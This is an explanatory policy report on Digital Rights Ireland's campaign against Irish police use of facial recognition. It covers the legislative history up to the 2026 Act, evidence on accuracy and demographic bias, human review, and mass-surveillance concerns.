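# Digital Rights Ireland's opposition to facial recognition technology in Irish policing

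## Who Digital Rights Ireland is and what the government proposed

Digital Rights Ireland (DRI) is a campaign group that works on privacy and surveillance. Its best-known success is a 2014 case in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the bloc's rules on storing phone and internet records. Since 2022, DRI has opposed plans to let Ireland's national police force, An Garda Síochána (the Garda; its officers are gardaí), use facial recognition technology (FRT). This software turns a face in an image into a set of numbers and scores how similar it is to other faces. Three successive justice ministers pushed the plans forward, and a version of them became law on 16 July 2026 as the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026 (the 2026 Act).

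DRI has mostly acted in this dispute together with the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a general civil liberties organisation whose policy officer Olga Cronin has done much of the public arguing. The DRI figures who appear repeatedly are TJ McIntyre, its chair and a law academic at University College Dublin; Antóin Ó Lachtnáin, a director; and Simon McGarr, its solicitor. DRI seems to have published little about facial recognition on its own, so its joint texts with ICCL are the best guide to its position. ICCL has sometimes gone further on its own. McGarr also writes a personal newsletter, in which the views are his own.

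### How a face search works

A search usually begins with a picture of someone the police can't name, such as a still from a shop's CCTV. The software finds the face and computes a biometric template, a set of numbers that can be compared with those of other faces. It scores the template's similarity to each one in a reference database and lists the faces that score above a threshold set by the system's operator. A person still has to decide whether any of these candidates is the right one. A threshold that is too low fills the list with strangers, while one that is too high makes the software miss the person the police want. No setting eliminates both errors, as ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland's *Submission to the Joint Oireachtas Committee on Justice* (2024) explains. Gardaí can also use the same method without knowing anyone's name, to look for every other appearance of a face in a collection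 of footage.

Live use means scanning people as they walk past a camera and comparing them immediately. Retrospective use means searching recorded footage. The government has put retrospective use first and left live use for later. The line between the two is not firm, because it depends on how soon after recording a search may take place. ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland pointed out that the government's 2023 plan set no minimum delay, so a search a few minutes after the event could count as retrospective. In the 2026 Act, "retrospective" covers anything "other than in real time".

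### From a conference speech to a statute

The proposal dates from 25 May 2022, when Helen McEntee, then Minister for Justice, spoke at the annual Garda conference in Westport. The Law Society of Ireland, in *Doubts expressed on garda use of facial recognition tech* (2022), reported that she would ask the cabinet to add facial recognition to the Recording Devices Bill, which covered body-worn cameras, CCTV and number plate recognition and was due to become law by the end of that year. She planned to amend the bill at committee stage, when legislators examine a bill line by line after the main debate on its principles. She denied that this would lead to mass surveillance. ICCL called the same day for a ban on police use of the technology.

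In June, nearly fifty academics and campaigners responded with a letter to The Irish Times. Ó Lachtnáin, McGarr and McIntyre all signed, each with his DRI role beside his name. (The signatories describe themselves as coming from seven universities and 12 NGOs, though the affiliations under the letter include 13 NGOs.) They wrote that there were "currently no circumstances" in which police facial recognition could be safely rolled out in Ireland, and they asked for "a full moratorium". They also objected to the procedure, arguing that a committee-stage amendment would skip the usual chances for consultation and debate just before the EU settled its rules on artificial intelligence.

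The procedural complaint had more immediate effect than the others. In February 2023 Simon Harris, then justice minister, told the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) that he still planned to bring the amendment forward, with a code of practice attached, according to The Irish Times' *Garda use of body cameras and facial recognition technology debated in Dáil* (2023). In April the Tánaiste (deputy prime minister), Micheál Martin, backed fast-tracking it for "very selected specific circumstances", according to The Irish Times' *Rush to give Garda facial recognition technology is ill judged* (2023). But members of the Green Party, which was in the coalition, and of Labour, an opposition party, wanted rules this complicated to have their own bill, Biometric Update reported in *Privacy advocates upset at back door tactics for Irish facial recognition law*.

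By 5 July 2023 the government planned to legislate for facial recognition in a separate bill, which the chair of the justice committee called "a wise approach" in a sitting recorded by the Oireachtas (2023), the Irish parliament. The government most likely dropped the amendment because of pressure from the Greens and Labour, though the evidence for that is circumstantial. The Recording Devices Bill went ahead without facial recognition and became the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) Act 2023 (the 2023 Act). ICCL and DRI still objected to other parts of the bill. On 5 July they sent legislators a long list of proposed amendments on matters such as number plate tracking without a judge's approval, according to ICCL's *Secret tracking of people's vehicles using ANPR* (2023).

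On 14 December 2023 the government published its general scheme for facial recognition, the outline of a bill that ministers release before the full drafting. The separate bill had been on the way since the summer, but ministers found their most vivid example of the need for it in the riots of 23 November, when crowds looted shops and fought gardaí in central Dublin. Under the scheme, a garda could have asked a chief superintendent for permission to run a face search, using any images the force lawfully held or could lawfully access, to identify someone, locate them or follow their movements.

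The justice committee took evidence on 13 February 2024. McGarr appeared for DRI and Cronin for ICCL, alongside the Data Protection Commission, the Law Society and the Garda Commissioner, Drew Harris. The Oireachtas transcript shows that each organisation had three minutes for its opening statement, and that the chair acknowledged the committee had expedited its scrutiny. On 27 February the committee published its report, which made 32 recommendations, according to a later Oireachtas digest. In the report, members accepted that the technology would bring "significant benefits" in Garda time, and said that any introduction had to be balanced against possibly long-lasting effects on fundamental rights. ICCL's account of the report was harsher, and Connolly (2024), in *Justice Committee highlights serious deficiencies with Facial Recognition Technology bill*, pointed to the committee's request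 that the Garda clarify how it intended to use the technology.

No bill followed before the general election at the end of 2024. In April 2025 the new Minister for Justice, Jim O'Callaghan, said the coming bill would exclude live facial recognition, which the government would introduce through a later bill for terrorism, national security and missing persons. Biometric Update reported the announcement in *Irish politicians clash over regulation allowing police use of facial recognition*. The bill arrived in December 2025. It replaced the 2023 scheme's "biometric identification" with "biometric analysis", a new term for the automated sorting of people in investigation material without checking them against a database of named individuals. The main legal dispute over the 2026 Act is whether that distinction holds under EU law.

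The Dáil passed the bill on 13 May 2026. It then went to the Seanad, the upper house, where a late government amendment added a further purpose, cooperation with police forces outside Ireland. In *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, published in his personal newsletter, The Gist, McGarr objected that gardaí could now run an analysis for a foreign force over any criminal offence, however minor. The text of the 2026 Act confirms this. For the Garda's own investigations, the offence must be "arrestable", which in Irish law means it can carry five years in prison or more.

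### The State's case

The government's argument for facial recognition is mostly about the time it takes to search footage. Gardaí have said for years that they can only detect digital crime with digital tools, according to a briefing paper by the Oireachtas (2025). Commissioner Harris told the justice committee that footage from the night of the Dublin riots ran to 22,000 hours, which would take 916 days to play end to end. The Irish Examiner's *Facial recognition technology* describes identifying those involved as a colossal and largely manual task.

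O'Callaghan made the same case when he announced the bill. Teams of gardaí could spend "months and months" going through CCTV and phone footage, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures government approval to publish legislation*, and software that sorts and filters images would save thousands of working hours. He added that gardaí have little time when identifying the suspect in a serious crime or tracing a missing person. In missing-person cases, the 2026 Act allows a search even when nobody suspects a crime. Another argument was that officers who investigate child sexual abuse and human trafficking have to look at large amounts of harrowing material, and the software could spare them some of it.

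McEntee argued in 2022 that the technology could protect innocent people too, by exposing mistaken identity. By the time of the 2025 bill, the government could cite police forces elsewhere in the EU that already used such tools. It also promised that results would not lead to automated decisions, that a trained member of the Garda would review each result, and that a High Court judge would monitor the system and report every year to the Taoiseach, the prime minister.

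The 22,000 hours show that the burden of watching footage is real, and the critics' texts do not really dispute it. They don't show how much of that burden a face search would lift, and O'Callaghan's department did not explain how it arrived at the "thousands" of hours it cited when it announced the bill. In the riot example, software that gathers every clip of the same man, masked or unmasked, could save a great deal of viewing if enough of him is visible, but it cannot identify him by name. For that, gardaí would need traditional police work or a search against a database, and the government has left database searches to a second bill. Finding a missing person is easier because the police start with a known face and only need to find it.

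The range of crimes has also grown since the first announcement. McEntee's examples in 2022 were child abduction, child sexual abuse and murder. The 2023 scheme added robbery and public order offences, which ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland cited as a sign of mission creep. The 2026 Act covers every arrestable offence. A minister could fairly reply that rioting is a public order matter and that few people in Dublin considered it trivial in November 2023. But the argument for using facial recognition to find an abducted child does not by itself justify using it for every offence on the list.

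### What DRI asked for

DRI's request was more guarded than the call for a ban that press coverage tends to attribute to all opponents of police facial recognition. In their submission of 18 January 2024, ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland urged the government to "reconsider introducing FRT to Irish policing". They warned that a law with ill-defined methods and purposes would breach innocent people's rights and put otherwise secure convictions at risk on appeal. In their three-minute *Opening statement to the Joint Oireachtas Committee on Justice* (2024), they likewise asked the committee to urge the government to reconsider, because they believed the risks to fundamental rights were too high.

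At the hearing, they argued that the technology is unreliable, that it discriminates, that it makes mass surveillance possible, and that the scheme as it stood broke EU law. A government could in principle fix the legal problem by redrafting the scheme, but the other three objections are to the technology and what police can do with it. This is why "reconsider" is hard to interpret. Someone who holds all four objections would presumably be happy to see the plan dropped for good, but neither text explicitly asks for that.

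After the general objections the submission goes through the scheme section by section, "without prejudice" to what came before. That is a lawyer's phrase, and it means that by suggesting repairs the two groups were not conceding that the thing should exist. Turned round, their criticisms amount to a list of conditions for any law on face searches:

- A judge or an independent authority would approve each search in advance, in place of a chief superintendent.
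- The garda applying would have to explain in writing why a face search was strictly necessary and why less intrusive methods would not do. The application would also include a fundamental rights assessment for that particular search, and details of where the images came from and how good they were.
- A trained examiner who knew nothing about the case would run the search, so that a hunch about the suspect could not colour the reading of the results.
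- There would have to be evidence linking the people searched for, and the people searched against, to a specific crime.
- The law itself would fix the list of offences, the minimum delay after recording, and the power to create templates from ordinary images in the first place. On the two groups' reading the scheme assumed that last power without granting it.

DRI had a first preference and a fallback, and the 2026 Act can fairly be judged against both. The 2022 letter was firmer, since its signatories wanted a full moratorium and thought that no legislation could yet contain the risks. But a moratorium can end, and the word "currently" in their text left room for that. ICCL made the outright demands alone, without DRI's signature. It called for a ban in May 2022, and in October 2024, ahead of the election, it asked every party to commit to abandoning the plans, as McCourt (2024) reported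 in *Facial recognition tech could mean innocent people being misidentified as criminal suspects*.

By June 2026, with the bill in the Seanad, ICCL and DRI had narrowed their joint message again. They warned that without clearer limits the new powers risked weakening fundamental rights and reducing transparency, according to Biometric Update's *Ireland body camera bill prompts debate over use of recorded footage*. This trade press report is the source for DRI's part in the warning. The same month, Róisín Á Costello, a barrister and law academic, and Cronin published a fuller critique, *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights*. Both had signed the 2022 letter. Their article makes many of the points DRI had made, but DRI did not sign it.

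### Where things stand in December 2026

The President has signed the Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), but its new powers take effect only when the Minister for Justice orders it, and different provisions can start on different days. It is unclear whether O'Callaghan had made any such order by early December 2026. There is some reason to expect a delay, because the 2026 Act still treats the start of certain CCTV provisions in the 2023 Act as a future event.

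The code of practice must settle much that the 2026 Act leaves open, including the geographical limits of a search, how far back in time it may reach and how long gardaí may keep the results. The Garda Commissioner drafts the code and, before sending it to the minister, must commission a human rights assessment, consult five bodies, including the Data Protection Commission and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, and publish the text online for comment. DRI is not one of the five, so unless the Commissioner chooses to consult it, it would give its views through the public comment period. The Dáil and the Seanad must then both vote to approve the code.

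No draft code on biometric analysis seems to have appeared so far. The Garda consulted the public in August 2026 on a different power, live access to CCTV cameras that third parties run, as The Irish Times reported in *Garda bosses want public's view on the force using live CCTV* (2026). The power to use biometric analysis would be of little practical use until the two houses have voted on a code. Section 43C requires gardaí to follow "any applicable code of practice", which taken alone might let them begin before one exists, but section 43D lets them process the results only in accordance with "an applicable code".

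The second bill is further off. When the cabinet approved publication of the first in December 2025, it also let O'Callaghan start drafting the outline of another, on both retrospective and live identification. The Government of Ireland gave the example of automatically comparing a face with a database of people who have committed crimes. Gardaí could run such searches retrospectively for arrestable offences, missing persons and state security, and live within the limits of the EU's AI Act. The power to identify someone by matching their face against a database was central to the scheme DRI and ICCL opposed in 2024. The government does not appear to have published a general scheme for the second bill yet.

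## Accuracy and bias

Digital Rights Ireland and ICCL argue that even with good pictures, a face search returns a "guess list", and that no threshold rules out both false matches and misses. They say the errors affect women and people of colour more than white men. As a result, they argue, innocent people, especially from those groups, will be drawn into investigations that have nothing to do with them.

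Raising the threshold for a facial recognition match reduces false matches but increases missed ones. How unequally these errors fall across demographic groups varies between products, so it has to be measured for each one. Whether a wrong match harms anyone depends on what gardaí do with it.

### How a small error rate produces many wrong matches

Suppose gardaí are looking for one man among 10,000 other faces. The software wrongly matches 0.1% of strangers (its false match rate) and finds the right man 90% of the time. On average, it will produce 10 false matches (10,000 × 0.001) and 0.9 correct ones. Only about 8% of its matches (0.9 of 10.9) will be right, even though it correctly rejects 99.9% of strangers.

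If a stricter threshold lowers the false match rate to 0.01% and the hit rate to 70%, the search produces an average of one false match and 0.7 correct ones, so about 41% of matches are correct. However, three in ten searches miss the suspect.

All of this assumes he is among the faces searched. If he isn't, every match is wrong at either setting. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of faces. At the stricter setting, the chance is 63%. When f is very small, doubling the number of faces roughly doubles the risk. According to the note, a significant minority of algorithms don't follow this pattern, and some adjust their scores so that the size of the database doesn't affect the risk.

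### What the tests found

The best-known study in the submission's footnotes is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested whether three commercial products could tell men's faces from women's. They misclassified under 1% of light-skinned men and at least 20% of dark-skinned women. Birhane and Farries (2024) also relied on it in a separate academic submission, *Briefing for the General Scheme of the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices)*. But guessing someone's sex is a different task from deciding whether two pictures show the same person, so *Gender Shades* was a good reason to test face matching for the same flaw but weak evidence that face matching had it. The same applies to another study that both submissions cited, in which image-labelling models were more likely to tag Black people as criminals.

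NIST's 2019 study is more useful because it tested matching itself. Most algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups, though NIST stressed that the differences depended on the algorithm, the application and the data. ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland quoted that qualification in a footnote, but in their main text they described the biases as "deeply inherent", which is stronger than NIST's finding.

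NIST has kept testing since both studies were published. Its *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, treats misses and false matches separately. Misses depend heavily on photography. They are more likely when a dark-skinned person is badly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for a tall person. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because an algorithm can score the faces of one group as more alike than those of another. This can happen when the training data includes too few examples of the first group. Better cameras would therefore reduce misses but would not solve much of the false match problem.

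Error rates can still differ widely between demographic groups. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) gave an example in which about one search in 16 for an East Asian woman returned the wrong East Asian woman. For Eastern European men at the same threshold, the figure was about one in 1,300. He also said that a face search will now succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Even then he listed exceptions, including twins and covered faces, so the claim does not extend to a masked looter on a shop camera.

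The closest evidence to ordinary police work comes from Britain. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that UK forces use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 dataset made for London's Metropolitan Police. The volunteers came from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory mixed their photos with about 180,000 real custody photos, balanced by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

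With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table below shows the results with a threshold. The false match columns give the share of searches that returned a stranger when the person was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
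| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

By these figures, the 10,000-face example greatly overstates how often good software makes mistakes with good photographs. In 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80, half of them for people in the database, the software would find about 495 of those 500 people and return a stranger in 13 or 14 of the other 500 searches. The number of searches returning a stranger would rise to about 50 if all the searches were for Black women, and would probably be zero if they were all for white people.

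The pattern of errors is also more complicated than a bias against women and people of colour. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 0.4% for Black men, 5.3% for Asian men and 0.1% for white women. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software missed 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

A false match puts a stranger in the database at risk, usually someone from the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The laboratory found that whom the police search for can therefore matter more than the algorithm's own bias. It reweighted its results at the 0.70 threshold to match arrests in England and Wales, where most of those arrested are white men. Black women then made up 9% of the wrong top candidates, down from 37% when every group was searched equally. But they accounted for only about 1% of those arrests, while white men accounted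 for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates.

### Who sets the threshold

A force could avoid most of this bias by choosing a strict threshold. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained about losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

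This drop is much steeper than the laboratory's figures would suggest, since its test lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred when the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90. Either many of the lost leads were wrong or real police images score much lower than clear photographs of volunteers, and probably both are true to some degree. The Home Office would not tell the journalists which threshold police now use, but its *Summary* (2025) gives a hit rate of over 99% at the police setting, which in the laboratory's test meant a threshold of around 0.80 or lower.

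Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, did not hear of it until late November 2025, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called disappointing. This episode may be better evidence for DRI than *Gender Shades* because it involves matching by police in a neighbouring country, and those police gave up a less biased setting.

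The bias found in the UK database's facial recognition software doesn't prove that bias is inherent in the technology. The database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and the company says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory that tested the UK software found no demographic differences in retrospective searches with another company's algorithm, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The Home Office has bought a replacement for Cognitec that it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups.

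Accuracy and bias depend heavily on which product the Garda buys and how it sets it up, and the 2026 Act specifies neither. The Act sets no maximum error rate and does not require independent testing before use. Ireland's AI Advisory Council had urged the government in June 2024 to obtain "satisfactory independent evaluations" first, the Irish Examiner reported. Birhane and Farries wanted an independent auditor to set minimum standards for measures such as the false positive rate, and a ban on searches with poor-quality images. The code of practice could still include all of these requirements.

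The British figures are also hard to apply to Ireland because the laboratory compared clear photographs with custody photos. Under the 2026 Act, gardaí will compare faces within the material of an investigation, so both images may be poor. Grother warned that very low-resolution images can raise similarity scores between different people, which means more false matches as well as more misses. In this kind of search, a false match attributes a stranger's movements to the suspect, so gardaí who follow those movements until a mask comes off could end up with a clear picture of the wrong man.

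### Would a human reviewer catch the mistake?

The Garda's answer is that a person would make every decision. Andrew O'Sullivan, then its chief information officer, told the justice committee this in February 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Academics warn of facial recognition technology’s ‘chilling effects’ and potential social harm*. He described a tool that would filter footage and suggest cases for an examiner to look at.

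Police forces often give this kind of assurance, and ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland had already answered it in their January submission with the case of Michael Oliver. In 2019 Detroit police were looking for someone who had snatched a teacher's phone during a schoolyard fight. A facial recognition search of video from the phone led them to Oliver, and an eyewitness then picked him out of a photo line-up. He spent almost three days in custody. Unlike the man in the video, Oliver has a tattoo on his face. The charges collapsed after four months, according to StateScoop's *Facial recognition software tallies second wrongful arrest*.

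Several people had the chance to notice the tattoo. The witness was also a weaker check than they might seem, because a face search selects people who resemble the suspect. A witness may well pick one of them from a line-up because of that same resemblance.

Detroit police also wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over stolen watches, and Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) describes the settlement that followed. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she spent 10 hours in jail over a carjacking she had nothing to do with. A judge has since dismissed her lawsuit, though Detroit has changed how it uses the technology, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). At the time of the Williams settlement, Metro Times counted at least six people in the United States who had reported wrongful arrests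 linked to facial recognition, all of them Black.

Six known cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches produced them or how many mistakes went undiscovered. Wilding and Boffey found that UK forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024 and, by November 2025, had reported no wrongful arrests from them. That is some evidence for human review, but it relies on the forces' own reporting and leaves out people whom officers questioned and let go. The British government has asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone.

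Research on how well people compare faces gives some reason for doubt. According to Grother, good algorithms are far better than humans at matching strangers, particularly when the human is tired, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar ethnic group. Humans may do better at ruling someone out, by spotting a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures. Oliver's tattoo was a very easy test of that skill. If police use no threshold, the software returns a list even when the suspect is not in the database, and the reviewer is then the only safeguard.

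ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland held up the Dutch procedure, which requires several stages of expert review, as a model. An examiner who knows nothing about the case first judges the quality of the picture, then runs the search and studies the candidates. If one looks like a possible match, two more experts compare the faces independently. If they disagree, investigators receive the more cautious conclusion, and they must still look for other evidence. If the first examiner finds no possible match, another expert repeats the search from the beginning.

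Section 43C(8) of the 2026 Act requires only that one member of Garda personnel review the results and find them "of sufficient reliability" before the force uses them. The section does not define sufficient reliability or require training, a second opinion or independence from the investigation, so a detective hoping for a match could be the one who approves it. The government promised a trained reviewer when it announced the bill, and the code of practice could require one, along with blind review. On this point, DRI and ICCL's criticism of the 2023 scheme applies almost unchanged to the Act that replaced it.

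### If the errors became rare

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), whose algorithm the Home Office has chosen to replace Cognitec's, advertises first place in most of NIST's latest search tests, including one against 12 million identities. It also says its errors in a visa and border test fell by more than 40% in a year. Such a ranking can help a police force choose between products, but it doesn't show how well the software will work on Dublin CCTV, or which threshold officers will prefer once they start losing leads.

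ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland went further in their submission, writing that deciding the matter on a vendor's accuracy figure misunderstands the technology and ignores its long-term "chilling effects" on Irish society. They were right that the figure can't settle the question, but if false matches became very rare for every group, their claims that facial recognition is unreliable and discriminatory would lose most of their force. Some mistakes would remain because police run so many searches. UK police run about 25,000 a month, so even one harmful error per 1,000 searches would mean 25 a month. But ordinary policing also produces mistakes, and DRI would have to show that those from facial recognition were worse.

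According to McCourt, Olga Cronin of ICCL said in October 2024 that misidentification was the short-term danger, and that the long-term danger was the tracking of people as the technology became more sophisticated. The accuracy argument supports independent testing, a published threshold and blind review well, but an argument for keeping facial recognition out of Irish policing altogether would have to rest on what gardaí could do with correct matches.

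## Mass surveillance and whose faces are searched

Gardaí can combine many correct matches, each showing where a person was at one moment, to work out where that person lives, whom they meet and which protests they go to. ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland had this in mind when they warned in 2024 that the general scheme would create "a model of indiscriminate surveillance of people in Ireland".

Face searches can fairly be called "indiscriminate". To find one person in a crowd, the software must measure the other faces too, so it processes the biometric data of people nobody suspects of anything. The two groups added that stored footage would let gardaí press "rewind" on a person's movements without any evidence linking them to a crime.

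From the start of 2023, London's Metropolitan Police scanned an estimated 340,672 faces in 24 live deployments, which led to 57 arrests or out-of-court penalties, about one for every 6,000 faces. South Wales Police scanned 1.3 million faces in 2023, which led to eight such outcomes. Daragh Murray, a law academic at Queen Mary University of London, cited these British figures in evidence included in the Joint Committee on Justice's *Report on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of the General Scheme* (2024).

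The Garda's cybercrime bureau already uses software that groups images of the same person in child abuse cases. In the same volume, the force replied, reasonably, that this reduces the intrusion on bystanders because officers look at fewer of them. With software, a garda may see only the clips that seem to show the suspect, instead of watching a hundred hours of street footage and seeing thousands of strangers.

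But slow, expensive searches also protect people. Murray pointed out that the supply of trained officers has always limited how many people the police can follow, and that facial recognition largely removes this limit. If watching the riot footage takes 916 days, nobody will watch that much to find out what a troublesome activist did last month.

Murray also argued that people who fear identification may stay away from protests or keep unpopular opinions to themselves. He conceded that specific harm of this kind is hard to demonstrate in the short term, and some of his evidence on surveillance in general came from Uganda and Zimbabwe. So the chilling effect is plausible, but nobody has shown how large it would be in Ireland.

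### Live and retrospective searches

A live search finds only people who pass a camera while the system is running, whereas a retrospective search can cover weeks of recordings from many cameras. For this reason, ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland cited a 2021 European Parliament study that rated the risk of persistent tracking from retrospective use as "at least equivalent" to the risk from live use.

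One worry is that police could use facial recognition to reconstruct someone's life from recorded footage. How far back they could go would depend on how long camera owners keep their recordings and how many of those recordings gardaí collect. Live scanning poses a separate danger because officers can stop a person on the street within moments of a match.

The distinction also depends on what counts as the past. In December 2023, the government promised to search only recorded footage. This reminded McGarr of an Isaac Asimov story in which a machine for viewing history becomes a perfect spying device, because the past began an instant ago. In The Gist's *Saving Face*, he complained that nobody had defined "retrospective".

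The justice committee recommended a specific delay between recording and searching. According to a parliamentary library digest, *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill* (McLaughlin, 2025), the 2025 bill did not include one, and the Department of Justice replied by pointing to the bill's definition of "retrospective". That definition, "other than in real time", is now law.

If gardaí collected a new clip from a row of shops every two minutes and searched each one for the same man, they could follow him down the street almost live. Nothing in the definition clearly forbids this. The 2023 Act also provides for live feeds from third-party cameras, and following him would be easier if gardaí could record and search those feeds.

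DRI and ICCL proposed that a search should not count as retrospective if it could reveal where someone is now. A fixed delay before police can search footage would hinder some urgent cases, because the newest footage is often the most useful in the first hours after a child goes missing. The code of practice has to set time limits on searches, so it could impose a delay with an exception for such emergencies.

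### A bystander near the riots

A shop camera, a bus camera and a stranger's phone could all have filmed a woman walking home through central Dublin on the night of the riots in November 2023, even if she broke no law and, at most, saw a man smash a window.

Under the general scheme, gardaí could have searched for a possible witness by name or by face, because finding her would help to "progress an investigation". They could also have looked for her in footage from other days and places.

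ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland contrasted this with a riot example in guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators. In the example, police build a database of faces from the public's own videos, transport cameras, police footage and the media. The two groups reported the board's view that this may be unlawful if police do not first establish that each person included has shown severe criminal behaviour. That condition would exclude our bystander. Some evidence to the committee went further and claimed that the guidelines rule out facial recognition in riots altogether.

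The 2026 Act gives her more protection than the scheme did. Gardaí may search only for suspects, victims, missing people and threats to the security of the State, so they could not search for her merely as a witness. They also need reasonable grounds to suspect someone before searching for them as a suspect, and they can use only material obtained during the investigation. The table compares the scheme with Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025), as passed by the Dáil, and with the final Act.

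| | General scheme, 2023 | Bill passed by the Dáil, May 2026 | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | Any the Garda holds or can lawfully access | Material obtained in the investigation | Material obtained in the investigation |
| People gardaí may look for | Anyone, if it progresses an investigation | Suspects, victims, missing people, security threats | The same, with wider categories in foreign cases |
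| Offences | A list, including riot and robbery | Arrestable offences | Arrestable offences, or any offence in foreign cases |
| Search of a database of named people | Yes | No | No |
| Minimum delay | None | None | None |

The limits on whom gardaí may look for do not limit whose faces the software processes. When gardaí search riot footage for a man who broke a window, the software will also have to measure the faces of bystanders. If the software recognises no one in a recording, gardaí must delete the results immediately. It is less clear that this duty covers the data of a bystander who appears in the same clip as the suspect.

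The footage in the board's example is also much like the material gardaí would collect after a riot. The 2026 Act does not require them to remove onlookers from the footage before a search, and it has no special rule for footage of protests or places of worship. The joint criticism of the scheme still applies to the Act on this point.

How far back gardaí can search now depends mostly on how much footage they gather. They can ask shops and other camera owners for recordings under data protection law, and the Act sets no maximum on the amount. A murder inquiry might reasonably collect a fortnight of footage from an entire district, which would show the daily routines of thousands of people, so the code's limits on area and time will matter a great deal.

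A small change in the Seanad widened the power further. The version the Dáil passed let gardaí find appearances of an identified person "for the purpose of localising" him, meaning finding out where he is. The text the Oireachtas enacted reads "including for the purpose of localising", which makes finding him only one example of what the search may be for. Gardaí could also compile a record of a named suspect's past movements, which is very close to the "rewind" that DRI and ICCL described, though only for someone the law allows them to look for.

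### The ninth use

Garda leaders repeatedly said that they did not want software to identify people. Six days after the riots, Commissioner Drew Harris told the justice committee that the force wanted software to find each appearance of an offender in recorded footage, and that officers would then work out who he was. According to Biometric Update's *Irish police plan novel application of facial recognition to limit risks*, Harris called this "facial identification" rather than facial recognition, a confusing term for software that was not meant to identify anyone.

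In February 2024, Andrew O'Sullivan, the Garda's chief information officer, told the committee that the technology "does not make definitive identifications" and that the force had no reference database. McGarr noticed that O'Sullivan had said he was "primarily" talking about uses one to eight of the nine listed in the Garda's written submission.

The Garda had arranged the nine uses by their likely effect on privacy. The list starts with detecting an event, such as someone appearing on a deserted street, then finding objects, such as a car or a backpack, and following a person by what they wear or carry. Later uses rely on the body itself: searching for people by their physical features, grouping every image of the same unnamed person, and searching the evidence for a particular person, named or not. The ninth is a search of "a database of facial images (with associated identity)".

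McGarr argued in The Gist's *Facing Facial Recognition Down* that gardaí had worded their denials to leave out the one use that contradicted them. He was right that the submission listed this use, the last of nine, among the Garda's "intended" uses. But the expansion that the same document specifically proposed did not include it, and Harris told the committee, "It is not our intention to run images against a database". The force may have wanted the other eight uses soon and the ninth eventually.

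The scheme gave more reason for concern than the testimony because it defined biometric identification as a comparison with biometric data the Garda lawfully held. The Joint Committee on Justice noticed that this did not match what Harris had said and asked for a redraft. It also wanted to know where any database would come from and how people would be added to it.

The 2026 Act settled the first part of the dispute by excluding searches of a database of named people. But the Garda will soon have such a database. McLaughlin explains that Prüm II, an EU regulation on police cooperation, requires Ireland to set up a database of facial images that other member states' police can search automatically. The planned second bill would let gardaí search one too, though the offenders in the Government of Ireland's example are a much smaller group than DRI and ICCL feared would be searched.

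### The Public Services Card

That fear was about the Public Services Card, an identity card used in Ireland to claim welfare payments and get some other state services. In January 2024, ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland wrote that the State had unlawfully built a biometric database of 3.2 million cardholders' faces since 2013. Murray told the committee that face searches need a database to be effective, and that British police use one with about 19 million custody images. Ireland has no custody collection on that scale, so McGarr suspected that police might search the card's photographs instead.

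The government had ruled this out in June 2023. According to a Law Society Gazette report that McGarr quoted, gardaí would not be able to use public service databases such as those for the card or passports, scrape social media or buy commercial databases. Biometric Update's *Ireland to introduce a bill on retrospective facial recognition use by police* (2023) described the plan at that point as covering only historical video legally in police custody.

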